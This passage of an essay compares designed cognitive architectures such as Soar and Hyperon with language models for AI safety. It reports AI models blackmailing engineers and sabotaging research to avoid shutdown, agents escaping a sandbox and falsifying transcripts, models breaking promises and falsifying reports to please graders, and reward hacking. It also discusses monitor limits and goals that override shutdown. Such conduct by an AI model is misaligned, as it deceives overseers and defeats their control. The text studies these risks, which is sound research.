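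The main weakness is that training rewards descriptions that allow reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions. If it names the same king for every text about the dynasty, the reconstructor can learn what the name stands for, and training will fully reward the false detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

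More training alone does not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training with the standard method made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Rewarding descriptions that distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations limited this problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tools on auditing tasks, such as detecting that a model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some later got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as sources of hypotheses, give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, and check important findings by other means.

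In December 2026, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams' results show that people can understand parts of a model, with errors. But the teams had the models, the funding and strong reasons to want the original programme to succeed, so their change of course is strong evidence that nobody will fully understand a leading model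 soon.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitoring program can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. This works best on long tasks, because a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces. When a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent that needs twenty steps to break into a computer will probably write down some of them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that monitoring stays effective when a task requires several steps of reasoning.

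The clearest recent example is a failure to monitor written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated security test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's own estimate, made afterwards, that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale, but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

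Written reasoning can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer without any attempt to mislead. A model might find the answer to 17 × 23 in its layers and then write out schoolbook long multiplication. The working would be correct, but the model would not have used it to get the answer. A sentence in a model's reasoning may affect the answer, as a fact in Soar's working memory does, or the model might have given the same answer without it. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that this gap between written reasoning and computation is unavoidable, because a language model computes with activations and uses words only for input and output.

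Developers can widen the gap by accident. If they penalise a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it may stop mentioning cheating but continue to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the method promising but fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Training can also make reasoning more informative. In one experiment in the forum summary, researchers trained models to admit when they exploited a flaw in their scoring, and the share of exploits that went undetected fell from 88% to 6%.

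Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring leading models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. If this continues, people will depend more on reading models' activations, and the tools for doing so are newer and make more mistakes.

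### Correcting a model by training it

People can sometimes correct what they cannot read. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a fault in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios where this would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

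| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same |

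In the last set, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples hardly resemble the test. They still reduced misbehaviour to about zero, with 1/28 as much text. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Two of these models scored about equally well on the test. Training one on scenarios like the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the other, trained on advice, did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so this training had made the fault harder to detect without removing most of it.

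The advice may have worked because it taught reasons that also apply elsewhere, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. A score of zero on any sample of tests also does not show that a model never misbehaves. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of behaving well in 100 independent trials, so 100 clean results cannot confidently rule out a rate much below 3%. An agent that fails once in 10,000 decisions would fail about 100 times in a million.

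AI systems can now do some of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next. Each score was the geometric mean of the method's progress on several benchmarks. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 10% of the gap to perfect performance on three benchmarks would score 29%, rather than the ordinary average of 37%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. This discouraged agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of the rest.

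For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. It beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults they had addressed. This comparison favours the agents, because they could try again after a poor result and the researchers could not, and because the agents' winning score was the best of about 150. A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

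The side effects deserve more attention than the contest with people. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, so every method passed the check on general ability. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall by chance only once in 1,024 times. The tests used the same 200 prompts, so they were not fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss of ability that the check was too lenient to detect.

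Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with both sets of results, since Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over well and another did not, and Chen and colleagues chose faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Developers can usually reduce a fault if they have a good test for it, and if they keep some tests separate from training, they can check whether the improvement is more than superficial. If nobody has thought to test for a fault, they can do little more than hope that the training has also reduced it.

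### Editing a rule and retraining a network

Suppose engineers want the delivery robot to slow down when a person is ahead. In Soar, they can add the rule from the earlier example, which rejects going fast near people. The rule does not match in an empty corridor, so the robot will make the same choices there as before.

Now suppose that a very small network controls the robot, and that its score for going fast is

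score = w₁ × (in a corridor) + w₂ × (person ahead)

where each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. Before training, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0, so the score is 2 whether or not anyone is there. The engineers train only on examples with a person ahead. Both items are 1 in those examples, so gradient descent lowers both parameters equally:

| | w₁ | w₂ | Score with a person ahead | Score in an empty corridor |
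|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After one step | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After two steps | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot has learned to be cautious around people, but it has also become more reluctant to go fast in an empty corridor, even though none of the examples showed one. The engineers could prevent this by mixing in examples of empty corridors, if they thought of it. With a large network, which has billions of shared parameters, they would have to anticipate far more situations.

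Training can also have much stranger side effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, made a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. The same correction can also affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

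Rules have side effects too, as the clash between "require" and "reject" showed, but engineers can look for them more systematically. They can list the rules that mention speed or people, trace which ones can act together, and run a model checker as the copilot team did. After retraining a network, they mostly have to test its behaviour and compare it with how the network behaved before. Researchers are developing more direct methods. *Diff Mining*, a paper on the website of the research programme MATS, compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after training to reveal what the training taught it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine hazardous knowledge to separate modules during pretraining so that developers can switch it off later, though they have to plan this before training starts.

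Rules have an advantage only when people can say what is wrong in terms the program uses. "Reject going fast when a person is near" is easy to write, but nobody has written a comparable rule for "give honest advice". A few thousand good examples may teach a network more about honesty than any set of rules would.

### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove some things about trained networks. A common kind of unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Suppose a small network receives a number x between 0 and 1 for how clear the corridor is, and sets the robot's speed to

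speed = x − max(0, x − 0.5)

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method is to find limits for each part separately. The first part is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the speed is at most 1, which is too weak to prove the property. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter limit. If x is 0.5 or less, the second part is zero and the speed is x, so it is at most 0.5. If x is greater than 0.5, the speed is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The speed therefore never exceeds 0.6 for any possible input, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

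Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of these individually by eliminating many at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the tool Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has since included image networks with millions of parameters. Typical properties are that no change to a picture within a stated small range will alter the network's answer, or that a controller's output will stay within safe limits. These guarantees are useful, but they concern numerical ranges, and the networks are far smaller than a leading language model.

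Size is only part of the difficulty of proving a property such as "never deceives". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a small numerical range around one of them does not correspond to anything people care about. Somebody also has to define deception. Chen and colleagues' working definition for their benchmarks is reasonable: stating something the model "privately knows to be false" when under pressure. But a proof would need a formula for what the model knows, which again raises the problem of interpreting activations.

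Engineers could avoid this by defining deception as giving one answer under pressure and another without it, but then a model that changed its answer in response to a good argument would count as deceptive, and one that told the same lie every time would count as honest. Proving that every statement is true would not be enough either. A robot that crossed an operating theatre just before midnight could mislead people minutes later by truthfully reporting that it had not been in there today. A designer who wanted to prove that a Soar agent never deceives anyone would face the same problem of defining deception.

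Other guarantees do not depend on understanding the model. Mickens argues that any check that relies on a model's language can miss something, so the surrounding system needs protections that work regardless of what happens inside the model. One such protection is *taint tracking*, in which the system marks all data that come from the model, along with anything calculated from them, and blocks marked data from influencing certain things, such as the lock on a hospital's drugs cupboard. Engineers could check this protection in ordinary software, however large or poorly understood the network was. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that people cannot control what they cannot understand, though taint tracking would not stop the model from persuading a nurse to open the cupboard.

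## Designed goals, learned goals and whether they stay fixed

Whether a language model would try to talk a nurse into opening the drugs cupboard depends on its goals. A trained network has no labelled place for its goals, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or its activations. Supporters of designed architectures think that if people write a system's goals down, they can read them, correct them and perhaps stop them from changing.

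### Where a designed system keeps its goals

Soar fits this description imperfectly because, according to Laird, it has "no predefined structure for goals", so a goal is whatever facts the programmer's rules treat as one. An agent can also retrieve a goal from semantic memory, or learn one from an instructor, as Rosie does with each new game.

The goals a Soar agent pursues in practice also depend on its other rules and its learned values. The delivery robot's working memory might contain the goal "deliver parcels safely" while the programmer's reward rules reward only speed. The learned values will then favour speed wherever the hand-written preferences leave a choice open. Soar also gives each substate its own rewards, so the robot could learn to value short routes when it plans and smooth rides when it drives. Anyone who wants to know its goals has to read the rules that propose, reject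 and reward operators, and work out which rules prevail in each situation.

OpenCog's designers keep goals as Atoms in the shared Atomspace, where people can search for them. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, go further and describe an agent with an explicit list of needs, such as competence, nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). The agent tries to keep each need within a target range, as a body does with its temperature, and does not try to maximise any of them. At each turn it compares labelled actions, such as "empathise", "clarify" or "stay silent", and puts the winner into words only afterwards. The score of an action *a* is

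score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Mᵢ(a) × (1 − Dᵢ₁(a)) × (1 − Dᵢ₂(a)) × …

For each goal *i*, w is the goal's weight, M is the geometric mean of the considerations in favour of the action, and each D is an objection to it. In this invented example, a patient asks the agent whether a test result is bad, and all considerations and objections run from 0 to 1:

| | Nurturing (weight 0.6) | Legitimacy (weight 0.4) | Score |
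|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring lie | Considerations 0.9 and 0.9, no objection: 0.54 | Objection of 1: 0 | 0.54 |
| Gentle truth | Considerations 0.2 and 0.8, no objection: 0.24 | Consideration 0.7, no objection: 0.28 | 0.52 |

Telling the truth scores low on calming the patient straight away (0.2) and high on keeping the patient's trust (0.8). The geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, a little below the ordinary average of 0.5, because a high score makes up less for a low one.

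Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, to work almost like a veto, but in their formula an objection affects only the score for the goal it concerns. The lie therefore scores nothing for legitimacy but still has the highest total. A designer could fix this by applying such objections to the total score.

This example supports writing goals down, because a critic can find the fault on paper before anyone builds the agent. But the agent would also learn habits from the results of its actions, and a language model would suggest some of those actions. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that an explicit motivational architecture "can be gamed" if the system learns to simulate compliance while it optimises something else. They propose keeping auditable records of the system's states and actions, but they do not yet have a complete working system on which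 to test this.

### Misspecified and mislearned goals

A goal can go wrong in two ways. People can *misspecify* it, by writing down or rewarding something other than what they want. Or the system can *mislearn* it, by acquiring a goal other than the one they specified.

It is easy to misspecify a goal in Soar. Laird suggests that a robot learning to pick up an object could receive an intermediate reward based on its distance from the object, but adds that this "could have some issues". Suppose the robot receives 0.8 in every cycle that it spends beside the object, and picking the object up ends the task with a single reward of 1. With Soar's default discount of 0.9, waiting beside the object for ever is worth

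0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9² + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8

The robot will learn to stand next to the object and never touch it. Every rule is readable and works as written. The programmer could instead reward only the robot's progress in each cycle, so that standing still would earn no reward.

Language models also exploit misspecified rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a loophole, such as a misleading measure of success or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

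Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a mislearned goal in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to run to the right rather than to reach the coin. Nobody could have discovered this by watching it during training, because both goals led to the same moves.

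A programmer who wrote "collect the coin" as a goal would avoid this problem if they also defined what a coin is. That is simple in a game, but a robot's camera supplies only patterns of light, and most useful concepts are too complicated to define by hand. Designed systems therefore tend to take these concepts from trained networks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. If a designer gave a Soar agent the goal "see patients with pneumonia first" and relied on that network to identify them, the agent would in effect put one hospital's patients first, even though the goal would look correct to anyone who read it.

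| Source of the goal | Can people misspecify it? | Can the system mislearn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written goal, hand-defined concepts | Yes | No |
| Written goal, learned concepts | Yes | Yes, through the concepts |
| Written reward, learned motives | Yes | Yes |
| Training on human text and then reward | Yes | Yes |

Designing a system's goals therefore rules out only mislearned goals, and only if the system learns neither its goals nor the concepts in them. A small controller can meet that condition, but a generally intelligent system almost certainly could not, because it would have to form new concepts and would need goals that referred to them.

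### A written reward in a learning brain

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The larger, which includes the cortex, is a *learning subsystem* that starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world during life. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a *steering subsystem* that comes largely from the genes and supplies drives such as hunger and pain. Byrnes thinks somebody may build an AGI on the same plan. People would write the steering part, including the reward, and the system would learn the rest, including its motives.

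The steering part could be short, readable and fixed, as supporters of written goals want, but it has to guide a system whose concepts nobody has labelled. Genes can specify responses to rough cues, such as a smile or a cry, but not "be kind to Maria", because a child forms the concept of Maria only after meeting her. Learning then has to connect those cues with particular people. How this produces human social feelings is still largely unknown, so engineers cannot simply copy it.

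Suppose a hospital writes a steering rule that rewards its robot whenever a nurse scans a delivered parcel. The robot will come to value things that have predicted the reward, which might include helping the nurse and the beep of the scanner. If it has learned to value the beep, it may try to set off the scanner itself. The rule is also misspecified, because it rewards scans, while the hospital wants parcels to reach the right people.

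Byrnes treats these as separate problems, and a brain-like system can have both. LeCun's 2022 design, which has fixed drives and trained modules, is in a similar position. Such designs are still better than having no written reward, since people can at least examine and improve the part they wrote. But people cannot tell from that part what motives the system will develop.

### Learning to please the grader

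Reinforcement learning can also teach a capable model to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. During training, a reward-seeking model can look exactly like one with the goals its developers intended, because the grader usually rewards behaviour that fits those goals.

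To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If both copies followed the grader's preference, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised it as a test.

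They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, having trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, except that the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of one training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the model's choices changed much less across the stages.

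Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents again gave two copies opposite beliefs about the grader:

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
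| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents did not teach the late model to be dishonest, because it had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from them. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. That belief is a poor basis for trust, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The result was similar in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

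These figures come from one run of an older model and do not describe any released product. The researchers also tested two open models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other, so the effect varies a good deal between models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for things nobody had authorised.

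More varied training may help prevent mislearned goals. If Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin around during training, the agent would probably have learned to look for it. But variety may also encourage reward-seeking. If training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts at one kind of task, a habit that works only on that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If the same number of successes is spread across 1,000 kinds of task, each specialised habit is reinforced about 10 times, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

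*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could show whether variety has the same effect in real training runs. If it does, adding more tasks may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get full marks on those too.

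A designed architecture that learns from reward can also learn to generate the reward without doing the work. If a Soar agent acquired an operator that wrote rewards directly into its working memory, reinforcement learning would come to favour that operator over useful work. A programmer can leave such an operator out of a small Soar agent, but ruling it out is much harder in a system that writes its own code.

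### Limiting what a system can change

A MeTTa program can rewrite itself completely, so a goal in the Atomspace can disappear or change unless something protects it. One answer is to let the system improve only within fixed limits, as Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues did in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). Their system, AERA, starts from a small "seed" of knowledge and goals that its designers write. It improves by building and revising many small models of itself and its surroundings, and by giving more time to the lines of reasoning that seem most valuable. It keeps improving after it leaves the laboratory, but within limits its designers set. A prototype learned to take part in a spoken conversation by observing people.

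The boundaries can protect the wording of a goal without protecting its meaning. Suppose a robot of this kind has a fixed constraint against going fast near people, and then revises the model it uses to recognise them. If the new model no longer recognises people in wheelchairs, the robot will go fast near them even though the constraint hasn't changed. To prevent this, engineers would also have to stop the robot from changing its concept of a person, but then it couldn't learn to recognise people better.

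In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed parts would hold in a system of human-level intelligence or above, because its adaptable parts would often find a way around them. The system could also get people to change the fixed parts by asking, bribing or bargaining. He has similar doubts about using one AI to guard another, because the guardian would need good motives too. Instead, he wants the system itself to care about how its goals change.

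### Goals about goals

Goertzel calls such aims *metagoals*. The simplest is that each change to the system's goals should be smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor:

d(Gₜ₊₁, Gₜ) < c × d(Gₜ, Gₜ₋₁), with c < 1

Here Gₜ is the set of goals after rewrite *t*, and d measures the distance between two sets of goals. If the first rewrite moves the goals by 10 units and c is 0.5, the next moves them by less than 5, the one after by less than 2.5, and the total stays below 20. If c is 0.9, the total could approach 100. The goals converge in both cases, but possibly far from where they started.

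Goertzel argues that a system with this metagoal will behave, on average, like a *contraction*, a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor each time. A standard theorem says that repeating a contraction always leads to the same fixed point. To see what this would mean for goals, suppose a single number between 0 and 1 represents how much weight a system gives to safety, and each rewrite halves the distance to a fixed point at 0.3:

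| Designers' choice | After 1 rewrite | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3006 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2998 |

After ten rewrites, the system's goals are only 0.1% of their original distance from the fixed point. They have become extremely stable, but they are nearly the same whether the designers began with a cautious system or a reckless one. A contraction preserves the designers' goals only if those goals are already at the fixed point.

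The metagoal also seems unlikely to produce a contraction. Take two systems that start at 0.1 and 0.5. Both add 0.1 to their number, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on. Each system satisfies the metagoal if c is 0.6, but one ends up at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, as far apart as they began. The designers' choice then does make a difference, which is good for them, but the theorem no longer applies.

Goertzel expects chance events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly instead of letting them settle completely. But the metagoal compares each set of goals with the previous set, not the original. If each rewrite moved the goals by 0.01 in a random direction and nothing pulled them back, 10,000 rewrites would typically leave them about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 from where they started. An auditor who checked each rewrite separately would see only changes of 0.01. Comparing every version with the first would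 be a simple precaution, though it would also hinder improvements that people wanted.

Goertzel gives seven reasons why the argument might fail in practice. The metagoal might have too little influence, rare events might cause very large changes, or the system might have several stable states and jump between them. The distance measure might also miss what matters. "Never go fast near people" and "never go fast near people unless late" differ by only two words, so a measure that compared wording would rate them as almost the same goal. He also considers systems that can revise the metagoal and the distance measure themselves, which adds ways for such a measure to go wrong.

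Other metagoals let the goals evolve, but only at a limited pace. Limiting each step still allows large changes over time. If each rewrite can increase a goal's weight by 5%, ten rewrites can increase it by 63%, and a hundred can multiply it by about 130.

For one version of this metagoal, Goertzel relies on Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which has three main conditions. Applied to an AI system, they concern the probabilities of its possible states:

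- Compactness: the system stays within a limited range, so that a finite number of examples comes close to covering everything it might become.
- Convexity: a blend of any two patterns of behaviour that the system could have is also one it could have.
- Continuity: a small change now leads to only a small change in the probabilities later.

The metagoal is for the system to keep itself in a condition where all three hold, so the system has to achieve them and its designers cannot simply assume them. If it succeeds, the theorem guarantees that a stable pattern exists, but not that the system will find it or that people would like it. Goertzel presents the mathematics as a sketch, not a full proof, and wants experiments as well as further theory.

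He thinks the search for stable changes would also encourage a system to stay simple enough to understand itself. This is plausible, since a system that could not predict the effects of a rewrite would struggle to control them. But a highly intelligent system could understand itself well and still be too complicated for people to understand.

Goertzel's last suggestion is a flexible mixture of metagoals. The system would normally keep its goals stable or let them change slowly. It would accept faster change if it were failing badly at its existing goals, and it could set aside these limits on change altogether if they seemed to make its survival or growth impossible. This might suit an explorer on a distant planet, but it is alarming in a system that people may need to shut down, because trying to shut it down could lead it to set the limits aside.

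The conversational agent described earlier has its own contraction condition, meant to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour. Mikeda and Goertzel have not finished connecting this condition to the scoring rule that chooses the agent's actions, so even a proof that the agent's motivational state is stable would not yet establish much about what the agent would do.

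### Stable goals and good goals

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system's goals can remain stable once it is intelligent enough. Such a system could simulate the consequences of a change before making it. He had not found a way to prove the same for a system of barely human intelligence, which is far less able to model itself.

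OmegaClaw, his team's current agent, is less capable still, but it already sometimes misunderstands what a user wants and occasionally rewrites its own code into a state that no longer works. In response, the developers had the agent clone itself and test changes on the clone first. This is a sensible way to catch changes that break the agent, but it is less likely to catch a change in the agent's goals, because the clone could still work very well towards the wrong ones.

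Shapira's strongest objection was that the early, unstable versions might settle on goals that are terrible for people, and that greater intelligence would then make those goals permanent. Goertzel's mathematics does not rule this out, so the arguments for stable goals are reassuring only if a system's goals are good when it becomes stable. Goertzel thinks a compassionate system with the right architecture would probably remain compassionate as it improved, but he has tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind.

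Shapira and Goertzel both want concern for people to be near the centre of an AGI's goals. Shapira considers this hard to achieve, while Goertzel compares it to raising children, which he says usually works out well if the parents are loving. Shapira points out that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agrees that the capacity for it is innate and says designers would have to build something comparable into an AGI's motivational system. But nobody knows how to write that part, and Byrnes identified the same problem with human social feelings.

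They also disagreed about the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goals. Goertzel accepts that a highly intelligent system with horrible goals is probably possible, but he thinks the idea is misleading because people will build a particular mind and shape its values rather than choose one at random. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the possibility as a forecast, but it is less reassuring given his own fear that the first builders will care more about wealth and power than about people in general.

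### Goertzel's wider case for Hyperon

Since nobody can guarantee a system's goals, it makes sense to look for other protections. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, bases most of his safety case for Hyperon on these. He mentions a goal system that should preserve goals through self-modification, but he does not think an AGI has to share human values in every respect. The minimum he wants is "acatastrophe", which means that it never destroys or gravely harms humanity. He argues that the prospects for this depend on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

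| Question | What Goertzel expects from Hyperon |
|---|---|
| Does AGI need giant data centres? | No, it can run on ordinary machines in many places |
| Can people see what it is doing? | Yes, because much of its reasoning is readable |
| Will it improve suddenly? | Unknown, but people can follow the improvements |
| Can someone run a separate copy? | Yes, but the copy loses the benefits of the network |
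| Will the network stay ahead of copies? | Yes, because more participants make it stronger |
| Does AI help attackers or defenders more? | It depends, but many independent observers help defenders |
| Who is in charge? | A broad group of participants under agreed rules |

The best part of this case is that people can read the system's reasoning, at least where it happens in the Atomspace and not in a language model. They are more likely to notice a harmful change to a goal there than in a neural network's parameters.

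Readable goals are also easy to edit. Goertzel criticises open-weight models because anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards, but someone with a copy of Hyperon might only need to replace a few Atoms to change its goals. He answers that the copy would lose access to the network's shared knowledge and soon fall behind. That would help against a rival trying to match the whole network but, as Goertzel acknowledges, a terrorist group might need an advantage in only one area, such as designing a pathogen. He also concedes that a government might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for its own use, and that rich participants might take over the network's decisions.

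Accepting his case also means giving up one form of control. If an AGI ran on thousands of machines with no central owner, governments could not easily enforce a pause. Goertzel presents this as a fact that policy will have to accept. It would also be very hard for anyone to stop the system if its goals turned out to be wrong, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

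Shapira could not see how a world with many independent owners of superhuman AI would stay in balance. Goertzel replied that cooperating systems can solve more problems than competing ones, so superintelligent systems should tend to cooperate. He is more worried about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use these systems for their own ends. He has also found no proof that a system's goals will stay the same during that period.

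## Language models inside cognitive architectures

Systems that combine a language model with a designed architecture differ in which part makes the decisions. In some, a designed agent chooses the actions and queries a language model when it lacks the knowledge it needs. In others, the language model chooses the actions, and the designed software provides a memory and runs the model in a loop. Goertzel's team wants to move control of OmegaClaw from its language model into the Atomspace. Where decisions are made matters for control because no rule can override a prohibition in Soar, whereas an instruction to a language model is only one part of its input text.

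### A Soar agent that asks for help

An impasse marks the exact point at which a Soar agent's knowledge runs out, so it is a natural moment to consult a language model. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying blood samples and has to choose a lift. It could go through these steps:

1. Rules propose the north lift and the south lift, and nothing distinguishes them, so there is a tie.
2. A program turns the relevant part of working memory into a question, including the goal, the options and the reason for the impasse.
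3. The model recommends the south lift because the samples are urgent and the north lift is slower.
4. The robot compares this answer with its records of earlier trips. If it has none, it asks a nurse.
5. The robot stores a new rule: if the parcel is urgent and one lift is faster than the other, prefer the faster one.

The next time this happens, the rule fires and the robot doesn't need the model.

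CogRec (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends films and local businesses in much this way. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, first wrote about 500 rules for it. When Soar cannot choose between films, CogRec sends the model the user's tastes and viewing history, the candidates and the reason for the tie. In one example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. A parser turns those two reasons into conditions and the recommendation into an action, and Soar stores the result as a general rule that covers any genre and any film.

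CogRec leaves out step 4. Hu and colleagues rely on precise questions to keep the model from making things up, and describe no separate check of its answers. The missing check matters because an ordinary chunk reproduces reasoning that Soar carried out in a substate, but here the model did the reasoning, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. The simplified rule in the paper also marks matching films only as "acceptable", which makes them candidates. If the tied films are already candidates, the tie remains, so a working version would need a preference such as "better" or "best".

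One of the tests used a million film ratings and measured how often the next film a user chose was among ten recommendations:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Soar with about 20 hand-written rules | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0% |
| GPT4Rec, an earlier language-model system | 29.6% |
| CogRec | 31.2% |
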